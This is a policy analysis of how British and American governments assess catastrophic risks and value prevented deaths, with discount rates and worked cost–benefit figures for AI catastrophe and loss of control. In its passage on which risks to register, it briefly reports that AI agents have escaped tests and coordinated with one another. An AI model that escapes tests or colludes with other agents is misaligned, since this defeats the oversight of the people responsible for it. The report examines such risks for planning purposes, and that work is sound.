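The Lords committee wanted to go further and move away from forecasting separate risks. It recommended "generalised resilience", the ability of the country to withstand shocks that nobody has predicted. Oliver Letwin, who was responsible for resilience policy as a minister, similarly told the Inquiry that no amount of planning or scanning for new threats would ensure that the government always responded well, because surprises would still occur.

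Hallett proposed that officials also work backwards from what the country can do. If Britain could test people for a new disease, trace their contacts and isolate them on a large scale, a pandemic would do less harm and so pose a smaller risk. The government promised to pilot such a method by 2026. According to the UK Government (2025), work had begun with the Royal Academy of Engineering by the summer of 2025 on a version that considers the country's capabilities alongside the impact of a wide range of scenarios. Officials separately assess 23 response capabilities, and this year they had a team challenge the results for the first time.

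The Cabinet Office says pandemic planners now prepare for all five routes by which a disease can spread, so they no longer need to guess which germ will come next. AI planners could likewise start from the ways a system could do harm, such as through computer networks or people it had persuaded to act for it. They would not need a probability to then ask whether hospitals can work without their networks, or whether companies and regulators could quickly shut down thousands of misbehaving agents.

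Shutting systems down would do harm too. The Inquiry found that officials had not properly assessed the harm that responding to an emergency could do. UK output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. Switching off AI agents will become more disruptive as hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on them, and officials can weigh that disruption in advance only if a register entry describes the response as well as the threat.

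Generalised resilience helps against many dangers at once but does less to prevent them. Nobody will test AI models for dangerous abilities or protect them from theft unless someone has identified AI as a possible cause of disaster.

### Who should own the worst risks

Hallett argued that emergencies affecting the whole of society belong in a "wholly different category" from other risks. She recommended that the Cabinet Office take over preparation for them from individual departments. The government refused to end departmental ownership, arguing that the department that handles a subject every day knows it best. But it gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in risks that the NSRA rates catastrophic, its highest impact level.

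By July 2025, the Cabinet Office was jointly leading work on each of these risks and had written an internal plan for each, including the point at which it would take charge. After a pilot in December 2025, it is also setting up panels of outside experts to examine preparations for the crises with the greatest impact.

This is the strongest practical reason for adding loss of control to the national assessment as an acute risk. Under the government's definition, a scenario with the top impact score should qualify for the Cabinet Office's joint leadership, a response plan and outside review, however unlikely it is. The impact scale's low ceiling would help here, because a scenario in which AI agents killed 1,001 people would qualify as readily as one in which they killed everyone. This arrangement does not cover AI while the government classes it only as a chronic risk.

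The first scenario should be an incident that people could still contain, because emergency planners could do little about a permanent loss of control. Its plan would need to specify who can order companies to shut down their agents, and what evidence that person needs, in a crisis that might last only hours.

Critics also want someone outside the departments to check their work. In 2021 the Lords committee called for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a chief risk officer, to audit the government's preparations. The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the aim of stronger accountability but put off a decision on the office, out of concern that a new body might weaken the accountability of the people who manage each risk. In 2024 Hallett recommended an independent statutory body. The government again agreed that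 more outside scrutiny was needed, partly to reduce groupthink, and the expert panels followed.

The panels will be especially useful for AI because, without outside review, the Cabinet Office may be checking its own work. Since the government broke up the science department, the Cabinet Office may own the AI risk, lead central planning for it and run the national assessment.

*Are we ready?*, a November 2026 report by a second House of Lords committee, recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a senior official. That minister could press for an AI entry that crosses departmental boundaries, but would also have to handle floods, power cuts and supply shortages, any of which could easily take up all their time.

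### Public alarm and the problem of where to stop

Ministers may hesitate to publish an AI catastrophe scenario for fear of alarming people. The 2026 committee of peers told the government to stop being "squeamish" about threats, saying evidence suggested that people would respond to openness with trust, not fear. The 2021 committee had found that officials were too ready to keep risk assessments secret, sometimes because they feared criticism, and that this secrecy left councils and volunteers without information they needed.

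These arguments are strongest for dangers that people can prepare for. A household warned about power cuts can buy a torch and store water, but it can do almost nothing to prepare for loss of control of AI. Telling the public about that risk would instead let voters and Parliament judge whether the government is doing enough to prevent it. Ministers can inform them without publishing details that would help an attacker, for example by giving the number of scenarios in the departmental AI register and the likelihood bands officials have assigned to them.

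Deciding which risks to leave out is harder. If a very low or unknown likelihood no longer excludes a risk, officials could fill the register with every disaster somebody can imagine, and emergency planners would stop using it. The old cut-offs at least made clear which risks to exclude. Hallett accepted that no government can foresee everything, and adding scenarios or looking further ahead does not settle which speculative risks officials should ignore.

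Under one possible rule, officials would include a severe risk if somebody had observed at least some of the steps leading to it, or had good scientific grounds for expecting them, and if the government could do something useful about it. They would record which steps were still conjecture. An alien invasion would be left out because nobody has observed any of the steps or has good scientific grounds for expecting them. An AI-assisted epidemic would pass easily, because epidemics happen and AI has helped people with stand-in tasks for making a biological weapon. Loss of control would pass more narrowly, because agents have escaped tests and coordinated with one another.

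Such a rule would still depend on judgement, and a department could interpret "useful" to suit itself. But the rule would have put a coronavirus pandemic into the 2019 assessment. By then, SARS and MERS had shown that new coronaviruses could infect and kill people, and influenza had shown how far a respiratory virus could spread.

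## How do governments put a money value on preventing deaths?

Ministers could learn from a register entry for AI catastrophe how bad the event might be, but not how much to spend on preventing it. To decide that, officials have to put a money value on preventing deaths. Most rich countries use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists derive from what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety. Because the VSL is based on small changes in risk, there is a limit to how far officials can scale it up to an event that kills millions.

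### What a statistical life is

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in its guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people could each pay to cut their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, this would prevent one death in the group. If each person would pay $100, the group would pay $10 million to prevent that one expected death.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the payment divided by the risk reduction, here $100 ÷ 0.00001, or $10 million. No one in the group has put a price on a life or agreed to die for that sum. Because people often misread the term, the EPA has proposed quoting the value of a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death instead, which in this example would be $10. British officials use the term "value of a prevented fatality".

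An appraiser multiplies the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of deaths a policy is expected to prevent. The result often determines whether a safety rule looks worthwhile. In a review of 115 major US regulations, 70 per cent of the total benefits came from lower risks of death, according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*.

### Wages and surveys

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) either from people's actual choices or from surveys about what they would choose. The first method usually compares the pay of workers whose jobs are alike except for the danger. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death pays $1,400 a year more, its workers accept $14 million in extra pay per expected death, which is the estimated VSL.

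The wage method is based on real choices about money, but dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty, remote or done at night, and some of the extra pay may compensate for that. Workers may not know the risk, or may have no safer job to go to. People who mind danger least are the most likely to take such jobs, so their extra pay may be less than other people would want for the same risk. The data leave out children and retired people.

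Surveys can cover anyone and any danger, including an engineered epidemic, for which no market exists. But respondents don't have to pay what they promise, and most people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk should be willing to pay nearly $200 to remove a risk twice as large. If she offers only $120, her first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and her second implies $6 million, so the result depends on which question the researcher asked.

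American agencies traditionally relied on wage studies and European ones on surveys, though US agencies now use both. The OECD combined both kinds of evidence in a review of 277 studies from 49 countries. The average value per death prevented was about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million for OECD and high-income countries.

Most of that gap reflects what people can afford. The OECD advises officials to use each affected country's own value when a policy crosses borders, though it accepts a common value in some cases. Under the usual practice, preventing a death in a poor country would count for roughly an eighth as much as preventing one in a rich country. The money value of a global AI catastrophe would therefore depend heavily on whose deaths the appraiser counted and how. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson,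 Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) also notes that less research supports the figures for poorer countries.

### The official values

American agencies each set their own figure, and Britain uses two different measures.

| Body or measure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 base year, in effect from March 2026 |
| US Department of Health and Human Services | $14.1 million (range $6.6–21.5 million) | Deaths prevented in 2026, in 2025 dollars |
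| US Environmental Protection Agency | $7.4 million | 2006 dollars; about $12 million after inflation |
| UK value of a prevented fatality | About £2 million | Around 2020; rises yearly |
| UK value of a year in full health | £70,000 | 2020–21 prices, as of March 2025 |

The transport department valued a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure has since risen with prices and real incomes, but the method hasn't changed. The health department also started from older research, a review of studies with values in 2013 dollars, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026). Its high estimate is more than three times its low one, so the choice of estimate can decide whether many rules pass or fail. The EPA bases its default value on 26 studies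 it had collected by the late 1990s, 21 of them about wages.

In Britain, the transport department's data tables give the value of a prevented fatality, which rises each year with inflation and real income, according to HM Treasury. The *Green Book* instead values a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning a year of life in full health, at £70,000. That figure comes from a ministerial answer, HM Treasury's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), which predates the February 2026 rewrite of the *Green Book*. At £70,000 per QALY, a prevented fatality is worth about 29 years of full health.

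British bodies don't all use the same value. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) contrasts the £70,000 with the £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY that NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, was then using for most decisions. The gap with the United States is larger, as the British figure for a prevented death is roughly a fifth of the American ones. The OECD finds that US and Canadian values exceed European ones even after allowing for income. An AI safety rule that prevented the same number of expected deaths in each country would be valued about five times as highly in the United States as in Britain.

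Whether to adjust the VSL for age is also disputed. The US health department divides its VSL by the remaining years of a typical 40-year-old, with later years discounted, to get $611,000 for a year of life. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped create the American system, puts it at $600,000 to $800,000 in new estimates from labour-market data, according to the abstract reproduced by Solum (2026) in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that doubled the VSL for children, but withdrew it in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The OECD advises against adjusting for age at all.

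### The EPA's decision on air pollution

The largest recent change came in January 2026, when the EPA (2026) announced in its economic analysis of a gas turbine rule that it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, including premature deaths avoided. The agency said its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected especially to using one national average benefit for each ton of pollution, and to estimating deaths at concentrations below the legal limit, where it considers the evidence weaker. It will keep estimating emissions but will not put a value on their effects until it is confident enough in its models.

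The turbine rule is minor. The EPA expects it to save companies $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3 per cent discount rate, and to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by at most 296 tons in 2032. But the principle also affects much bigger rules. For its 2024 limit on fine particles, the EPA predicted up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032.

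Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency has published uncertainty ranges for decades and that expert panels repeatedly approved its methods. They add that the EPA still gives figures for companies' costs, which are also uncertain, and spends only a few lines on that uncertainty. Hubbell has an interest in the dispute, because he led the EPA team that built the software for these estimates. But the point about costs is hard to answer, because if uncertainty were a good reason to leave out the benefits, the agency would have to leave out the costs too.

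Viscusi told Newsday that a zero value for lives saved was "unprecedented". The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set limits, ABC News (2026) reported. That is possible in principle, but an analysis that states a rule's costs in dollars and only describes the illnesses it would prevent makes weak rules look better. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimated that repealing climate standards for power plants would forfeit health benefits worth more than double the savings the EPA had estimated.

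The decision did not stop American agencies from using the VSL. The EPA's general guidance still recommends it, and the health and transport departments both updated their figures in March. But decades of epidemiology link fine particles to early death. An agency that finds this evidence too uncertain to support a money value would have no grounds for valuing the benefits of a rule against AI catastrophe, though it could easily add up the rule's costs to developers.

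### From small risks to large ones

These values are based on very small risks. The average American worker has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of dying on the job in a given year, and the EPA says its regulations typically reduce yearly risks by up to 1 in 1,000. Economists define the value of a statistical life as the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, and that rate changes as the risk grows.

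Income is the most obvious limit. At the health department's median wage of $24.43 an hour, a full-time worker earns about $51,000 a year and $2 million over 40 years. A VSL of $14.1 million implies paying $141 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, which this worker could easily afford. At the same rate, removing a 1-in-1,000 risk would cost more than a quarter of a year's pay, and preventing a certain death would cost 277 years' pay.

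A simple model shows where the rate stops being accurate. Suppose this worker has $2 million to spend over a lifetime (W), gets less satisfaction from each extra dollar, and gets none from money after death. Let V be the VSL for tiny risks and r the risk of death. If satisfaction rises with money raised to a fixed power, chosen to fit V, the most the worker would pay to remove the risk is W × [1 − (1 − r)^(V/W)]. The least the worker would accept to bear it is W × [(1 − r)^(−V/W) − 1].

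| Risk of death | VSL multiplied by the risk | Most the worker would pay to remove it | Least the worker would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $141 | $141 | $141 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $14,100 | $14,100 | $14,200 |
| 1 in 100 | $141,000 | $137,000 | $147,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.41 million | $1.05 million | $2.2 million |
| 1 in 2 | $7.05 million | $1.98 million | $263 million |
| Certain death | $14.1 million | $2 million | No sum is enough |

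For risks of death up to about 1 in 100, the official rate is a good approximation of what the worker would pay. Above about 1 in 7, multiplying the official rate by the risk gives more than the worker will ever have. Real people also have savings, debts and children to provide for, but any model in which people pay out of limited resources will have a similar ceiling.

The values in the last column have no upper limit. The valuation of a large risk therefore depends greatly on whether the public must pay for its safety or those who create the danger must pay the public to accept it. Government appraisals normally use willingness to pay, which in effect assumes that the public must pay. The two approaches give nearly the same value for a road improvement, but their values could differ a hundredfold for a technology that its developers admit could be catastrophic.

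### Where the sum exceeds national wealth

The same problem appears when officials multiply the value of preventing one death across a population. American households have a net wealth of roughly $180 trillion. At $14.1 million per death, the value of preventing nearly 13 million deaths, under 4 per cent of the population, would exceed that wealth. Preventing the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be valued at about $4,800 trillion, some 27 times household wealth. With the British value, the total passes the national wealth of about £12 trillion at 6 million deaths.

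The pandemic in the UK register falls below that point. Preventing its 840,000 deaths would be worth about £1.7 trillion, over half of a year's national output. A country could still conceivably lose or spend that much.

Nobody could pay a total above national wealth, but the VSL can still be useful for rare catastrophes because governments usually buy small reductions in risk, and hardly ever certain safety from certain death. Suppose a programme reduced by 1 in 10,000 the chance that everyone in the United States would die. It would prevent 34,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth about $480 billion, or $1,410 per person. People could pay that, and the change in each person's risk is within the range that economists have measured.

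If the programme cut the chance by 1 in 100, the same arithmetic would give $48 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. One worker might spread a payment of $141,000 over a career, but a whole nation would struggle to do so at once. Whether the multiplication is legitimate therefore depends more on the size of the change in probability than on the number of deaths. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of thousands, so an appraiser may not know whether the multiplication is legitimate for a given AI policy.

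### Deaths that come together

Multiplying the number of deaths by the VSL also treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as equal to 1,000 separate deaths. Many people feel the disaster is worse. If they are right, each death in an AI catastrophe should count for more than a death in a road accident.

Surveys give little support for placing a higher value on preventing each death when many people might die at once. In the 1990s the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people in Britain about safety on the London Underground and on the roads. Respondents wanted to pay about 50% more per death prevented on the Underground, but because of the kind of danger, including their lack of control over it, rather than the possibility of many deaths at once. The psychologist Paul Slovic has found that people often feel less concern for each victim as the number of victims rises, which would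 lower the value.

The broader evidence is also weak. The OECD found that the type of risk made no significant difference to the VSL, except perhaps for cancer. A UK government review found limited evidence about how context changes the value of a year of life. These studies mostly concern familiar causes of death, and surveys about train crashes cannot show how people would value preventing millions of deaths at once.

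A better argument for giving weight to scale is that mass deaths also harm the survivors. When deaths are scattered, hospitals, employers and relatives can still look after the survivors, but if a tenth of a country died within a month, they would lose much of that support. Because this harm falls on the living, an appraiser should estimate it separately rather than include it in a higher VSL. Surveys about personal risk also rest on the assumption that everyone else will survive. The EPA notes that many people will pay more for a measure that protects others as well as themselves, and a threat to a whole country would endanger nearly everyone they care about.

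### What the figure leaves out

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated from the choices of living people, nearly all of whom were thinking about their own risk. The total for a catastrophe therefore covers only the remaining lives of the present population. An event that killed all 340 million Americans would count as only 1 per cent worse than one that killed 99 per cent of them, because the appraiser would add 3.4 million deaths and nothing for the generations who would never be born.

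The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that if all of humanity died, the deaths of the last 1 per cent would account for by far the greatest part of the loss, because there would be no future generations. Others reply that people who never exist have not been harmed. A government can take either view, but wage data cannot show which is right, and an appraiser who uses the VSL alone has in effect taken the second. If officials count future people, the weight they give them will depend heavily on the discount rate.

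The value of a statistical life (VSL) also leaves out the loss of institutions. Laws, scientific knowledge and the ability to govern have value beyond the lives lost when they collapse. Climate economists use a partial alternative, the social cost of carbon, which estimates the total damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide. But OHE's *Two numbers, one decision* warns that this measure and the VSL can differ about tenfold in the value they give to the same deaths.

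Loss of control over AI is the hardest case to value. If people permanently lost control of powerful systems but nobody died, there would be no statistical lives to count, so the calculated benefit of preventing it would be zero. RAND's researchers put this kind of harm in a separate category, reduced human capability, but gave it no monetary value. An appraiser could still describe the loss alongside the monetary total. Under EPA guidelines, which Hubbell and Krupnick quote in criticizing the agency, analysts should not omit an important benefit because they cannot express it in dollars.

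## How much does discounting reduce the value of preventing a future catastrophe?

Governments pay now to prevent deaths that would happen later. To compare the two, appraisers reduce future amounts by the social discount rate, a yearly percentage that the government sets. At the 3.5 per cent that Britain used until this autumn, preventing a loss of £100 in 30 years' time was worth £36 today. The choice of rate matters less for AI than this example suggests. If a catastrophe came in ten years, using the highest official rate instead of the lowest would cut the value of preventing it by about 40 per cent, which is small compared with experts' disagreements over its probability.

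### The formula behind the rate

The usual starting point is a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published the theory behind it in 1928:

r = ρ + μg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ (mu) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. When μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who has twice as much to spend. At 2 per cent growth, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so a pound received then does half as much good as a pound today. ρ (rho) covers reasons for giving the future less weight that are unrelated to its wealth. The main one is pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less just because it comes later.

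Britain's 3.5 per cent discount rate dates from 2003, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. The Treasury set μ at 1 and g at 2 per cent, the average growth in consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. It split ρ into 0.5 per cent for pure time preference (δ) and 1 per cent for a term called L. The rate is therefore 0.5 + 1 + (1 × 2) = 3.5 per cent.

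HM Treasury describes L as an allowance for unpredictable "catastrophic" and "systemic" risks that appraisers normally leave out. In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) for the Treasury, the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom write that L contains existential risk, the risk of death and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities".

### The catastrophe already in the rate

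An allowance like L makes sense for most projects. A new bridge would have no users if a disaster destroyed the country, so an appraiser should count its later benefits for a little less. An allowance of 1 per cent a year reduces the value of a benefit by about 10 per cent after ten years, 26 per cent after 30 years and 63 per cent after a century.

If all of L represented catastrophe risk, the Treasury would be assuming a chance of nearly 5 per cent every five years. That would put the end of the country in the same likelihood band on the national risk register as a severe flood. The Treasury has never said how much of L is catastrophe risk, and the share is probably much smaller. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent a year for the chance of human extinction, or nearly 10 per cent over a century.

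Appraisers therefore already assume some chance of catastrophe and use it to discount every future benefit. But the discount rate doesn't change when a policy makes catastrophe less likely, so the policy gets no credit for this through the rate. The Treasury concludes that a high L means "society should consume relatively more in the near-term". That is sensible if nobody can affect the danger, but if a government could reduce it, the same advice becomes a reason to spend less on prevention as the danger grows.

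At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, a benefit of £100 every year for ever is worth £2,857. If all of L is the risk of catastrophe, and a programme cuts that risk from 1 per cent a year to 0.9 per cent, the correct rate falls to 3.4 per cent and the same benefit is worth £2,941. An appraiser using the standard rate would leave out this gain of £84 for every £100 of yearly benefit that a catastrophe would have ended.

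Officials can recover part of this by putting a money value on the deaths a programme would prevent. But they still discount each future life for the chance that a catastrophe has already happened, possibly the same one the programme is meant to prevent. This distorts the value of lives more than the value of money, because L makes up a larger share of the discount rate for lives. Until this year's review the Treasury discounted health and life at 1.5 per cent, reasoning that a year of life does not lose value as people get richer. Without the growth term, only δ and L remain, and L makes up two-thirds of the rate. England's flood-defence guidance, *FCERM grant-in-aid*, applies the lower rate to risks to life but not to property, so saving a life 30 years from now counts for 64 per cent of what it would today, compared with 36 per cent for saving a house.

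A practical defence of the Treasury's approach is that hardly any project changes the country's chance of survival, and that departments free to choose their own L would have an incentive to pick one that favoured their projects. The flaw affects only a few policies, but these include policies on AI catastrophe, engineered epidemics and nuclear war.

### The 2026 review

The Treasury commissioned the review after receiving complaints during its 2025 Green Book review that the discount rate "unfairly undermines" schemes with distant benefits, Civil Service World reported. Freeman and Groom kept the Ramsey formula but changed most of its inputs.

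| Part of the rate | Old rate | Freeman and Groom's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth (μ × g) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = about 1.9% |
| Rare disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Rounding up, after comparison with market rates and other evidence | None | About 0.1% |
| L | 1%, for catastrophe and other unpredictable risks | 1%, for the risk that a project pays off least in bad times |
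| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The chance of disaster made the future count for less in the old discount rate, but makes it count for more in the new one. Both can be right because they concern different kinds of disaster. If nobody survives, nobody is left to receive the benefits. If people survive but are much poorer, each pound does them more good than it would do a richer society, so it is worth saving more for them. An AI catastrophe could be either kind.

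Freeman and Groom kept L at 1 per cent but redefined it to account for the fact that most public projects, such as railways, are worth most when the economy is doing well. This removes the oddity about catastrophe in principle, but an appraiser assessing an AI rule at the standard rate would still discount by the same extra percentage point a year.

They proposed a more useful exception for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe shocks such as pandemics and the largest terrorist attacks. The discount rate for these projects would start at 1.5 per cent because their benefits arrive when people need them most, but a department would need the Treasury's explicit consent to use it. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries called the idea particularly interesting and said it deserved further attention in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026).

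Britain's new programme for responding to incidents involving AI agents looks like social insurance, since it would be worth most in a crisis. Preventing extinction also fits the definition of social insurance, but the reasoning behind it assumes there are survivors who are poorer. For the largest projects, Freeman and Groom would have officials analyse the effects on welfare directly instead of using the standard discount rate, partly because such projects may change the growth rate. In a passage on environmental losses, they add that irreversible outcomes "such as extinction or lock-in" are better handled with real options, a method that puts a value on keeping choices open. A permanent loss of human control would be an extremely serious form of lock-in.

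The Treasury accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), Freeman's employer. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the discount rate to 3 per cent in the autumn Budget, and the Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October. The government will review the rate every five years.

### The American rates

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions for regulatory analysis. The 2003 version called for estimates at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate approximated the real return on long-term government debt. OMB included the higher rate, which approximated the pre-tax return on private capital, because some rules displace private investment. Agencies could add an estimate at a rate below 3 per cent if a rule had important effects on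 later generations.

In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 3 and 7 per cent rates with a single rate that follows the yield on ten-year government debt. That rate was 2 per cent, according to the White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024). The new circular also let agencies use lower rates for very distant effects and give extra weight to severe losses, because people dislike risk. Both changes would have strengthened the case for a rule to prevent an AI catastrophe. But in January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 told OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the one from 2003, so the 3 and 7 per cent rates apply again.

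OMB still publishes lower rates for cost-effectiveness analysis, in which officials look for the cheapest way to do a given job. In March 2026, it set these at 1.6 per cent over ten years and 2 per cent over 30, both in real terms. Its notice, *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (OMB, 2026), states that the rates "do not apply to regulatory analysis". An official comparing two ways to run a federal programme for 30 years would use 2 per cent, while one writing an AI safety rule would have to show the result at 7 per cent.

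The 7 per cent rate was meant for rules that displace private investment, and a rule that slowed AI development would displace a great deal of it. But the rate is based on investment returns that include a reward for taking commercial risks, so it is a poor guide to how much to discount future deaths.

### What the rates do to a future loss

The table gives the value today of preventing a loss of 100. Some of the rates fall over time.

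| Rate | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 30 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, then 1%, then 0.75% (proposed UK social insurance rate) | 86 | 64 | 34 |
| 2% (US, 2023 circular) | 82 | 55 | 14 |
| 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25% (proposed UK standard rate) | 74 | 41 | 8 |
| 3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5% (UK until October 2026) | 71 | 36 | 5 |
| 7% (the higher US rate) | 51 | 13 | 0.1 |

The British rates fall after 30 years and again after 75, mainly because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in the long run. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. For a benefit ten years away, averaging the two present values gives the same result as a single rate of 2.8 per cent. For a benefit a century away, the equivalent single rate is 1.7 per cent, because the 1 per cent case supplies nearly all of the average.

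The highest and lowest discount rates give present values that differ by a factor of about 300 for a loss a century away, but by a factor of less than two for a loss in ten years. Britain's move from 3.5 to 3 per cent raises the value of preventing a loss in ten years by only 5 per cent. The choice of rate therefore matters little to someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in the next decade. The probability estimate matters far more, since the two hypothetical experts' yearly figures of one in 100 and one in a million differ by a factor of 10,000.

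AI could change this comparison by speeding up economic growth. People who think AI could become powerful enough to be catastrophic often also expect it to make the world much richer. If consumption per person grew by 10 per cent a year, the Ramsey formula with δ at 0.5 per cent and μ at 1.25 would give a discount rate of 13 per cent, and a loss of 100 in ten years would count as 29 today. That rate would be right for lost property, but it would matter much less for lost lives, because raising the value of a statistical life in line with income would cancel most of the effect.

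Freeman and Groom want officials to treat lives this way generally, raising the value of health each year and then discounting it like any other benefit. They suggest a rise of about 2 per cent a year as a possible default. With their 1.5 per cent discount rate for social insurance, a life saved in 30 years would then count for 16 per cent more than one saved today. If the value of health grew by 1.5 per cent a year, in line with their forecast for consumption, the two would count equally.

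### Counting later generations

Discounting has a larger effect on the value of preventing extinction, because the loss would continue for as long as humanity would otherwise have survived. In a population of constant size, with equal numbers at every age and everyone living to 80, each person would lose 40 years on average if everybody died tomorrow. An appraiser who also counts people not yet born would add the years they would have lived. The next table shows the resulting total over 1,000 years, in years lost per person alive today.

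| Yearly discount on future life | Only people alive now | All generations for 1,000 years | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 3.5% | 19 | 29 | 1.5 |
| 1.5% | 28 | 67 | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 35 | 199 | Nearly 6 |
| None | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |

At official discount rates, counting all later generations as well as people alive today makes the loss between a fifth larger and about two and a half times as large. With no discounting, the loss is 25 times as large over 1,000 years and 250 times as large over 10,000, limited only by how long humanity is expected to last. For an extinction risk in the next decade, deciding whether to count unborn people and whether to discount their lives can therefore change the estimated loss far more than choosing between rates of 2 and 7 per cent.

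Whether to count the lives of people who would never exist because of a catastrophe is a separate decision from which discount rate to use. Someone who believes that people who never exist cannot lose anything will use the first column whatever the discount rate. Counting those lives still gives a modest total if the government discounts them at 1.5 per cent.

### Should pure time preference be zero?

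Ramsey himself thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, urged the Treasury to set δ at zero because a higher value favours present generations over future ones, which it finds hard to justify morally. At a discount rate of 0.5 per cent a year, one death today counts for as much as 12 deaths 500 years from now. At 1.5 per cent, it counts for as much as 1,700. Most people would not accept that a death matters less because it happens far away, and defenders of a zero rate see no reason to treat distance in time differently. They can still discount for growth, or for the chance that the future never arrives, because these depend on facts about the world rather than on a preference for the present.

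One argument for a positive rate is that people are impatient, and a democratic government should respect what its citizens want. Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the York Health Economics Consortium, gives the example of children counting down the days to a birthday. But a child who wants her birthday sooner is trading off parts of her own life, which doesn't show that she may discount someone else's. Freeman and Groom give 0 and 0.5 per cent as the plausible values for δ, and found few good estimates of what the public wants for society as a whole.

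Economists including Kenneth Arrow made the stronger objection that, if every generation counts equally and investment keeps paying a return, the living should make enormous sacrifices for their descendants. In the simplest model, with no pure time preference, a society should save a share of its income equal to 1 divided by μ. With μ at 1.25, that is 80 per cent. No government could ask for that much, and many people think a moral rule requiring it must be wrong. A small positive δ doesn't solve the problem. If investment earns 5 per cent, a δ of 0.5 per cent lowers the share only to 72 per cent. The objection shows that there are limits to the sacrifice a government can ask of the living, but a government could set those limits openly without giving later lives less weight.

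Others defend partiality, arguing that a government may owe more to present citizens and their grandchildren than to people 500 years away, just as parents may put their own children before strangers. This view justifies some discount, but not a constant yearly one. A constant rate would mean owing people born in 2500 noticeably more than people born in 2520, which would be strange when nobody alive now will have any connection with either.

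Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5 per cent. They also advised the Treasury to stop running a second calculation with δ at zero for very long-term projects, so that appraisers give one answer. Officials would instead show ministers the undiscounted benefits year by year and discuss fairness between generations separately. For effects beyond 125 years, they would analyse welfare directly. This would make the ethical choice easier to see, provided ministers get the yearly benefits alongside the single figure. For an AI catastrophe, the yearly figures would also show how much of the benefit depends on people not yet born.

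## What does cost–benefit analysis say governments should spend on AI risk?

A programme that made human extinction even slightly less likely would be worth trillions of dollars at the value the US government places on preventing deaths. Most economists who have done this calculation for AI conclude that governments spend too little on reducing the risk. But an appraiser has to state how much a programme would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that for AI.

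### A worked calculation

Suppose advanced AI has some chance of killing all 340 million Americans within ten years, and a federal programme would cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The expected number of deaths falls by 340,000. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a round figure below those used by the health and transport departments, this reduction is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per American. Each person's risk changes by only 1 in 1,000, which is small enough for the VSL to apply. If the catastrophe would come at the end of the ten years, discounting at 7 per cent, the higher official rate, reduces the benefit to about $1.7 trillion, which is still about 17 times the cost of a $100 billion programme.

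In Britain the same cut would prevent 67,000 expected deaths, worth about £134 billion at £2 million each.

Appraisers rarely know directly how much a programme would cut the probability of catastrophe, so they have to multiply the starting probability by the share of the risk the programme would remove. The table gives the undiscounted benefit to the United States for different combinations of these two numbers.

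| Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Programme removes 10% of the risk | Programme removes 1% | Programme removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $34 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $340 billion |
| 1% | $3.4 trillion | $340 billion | $34 billion |
| 0.1% | $340 billion | $34 billion | $3.4 billion |
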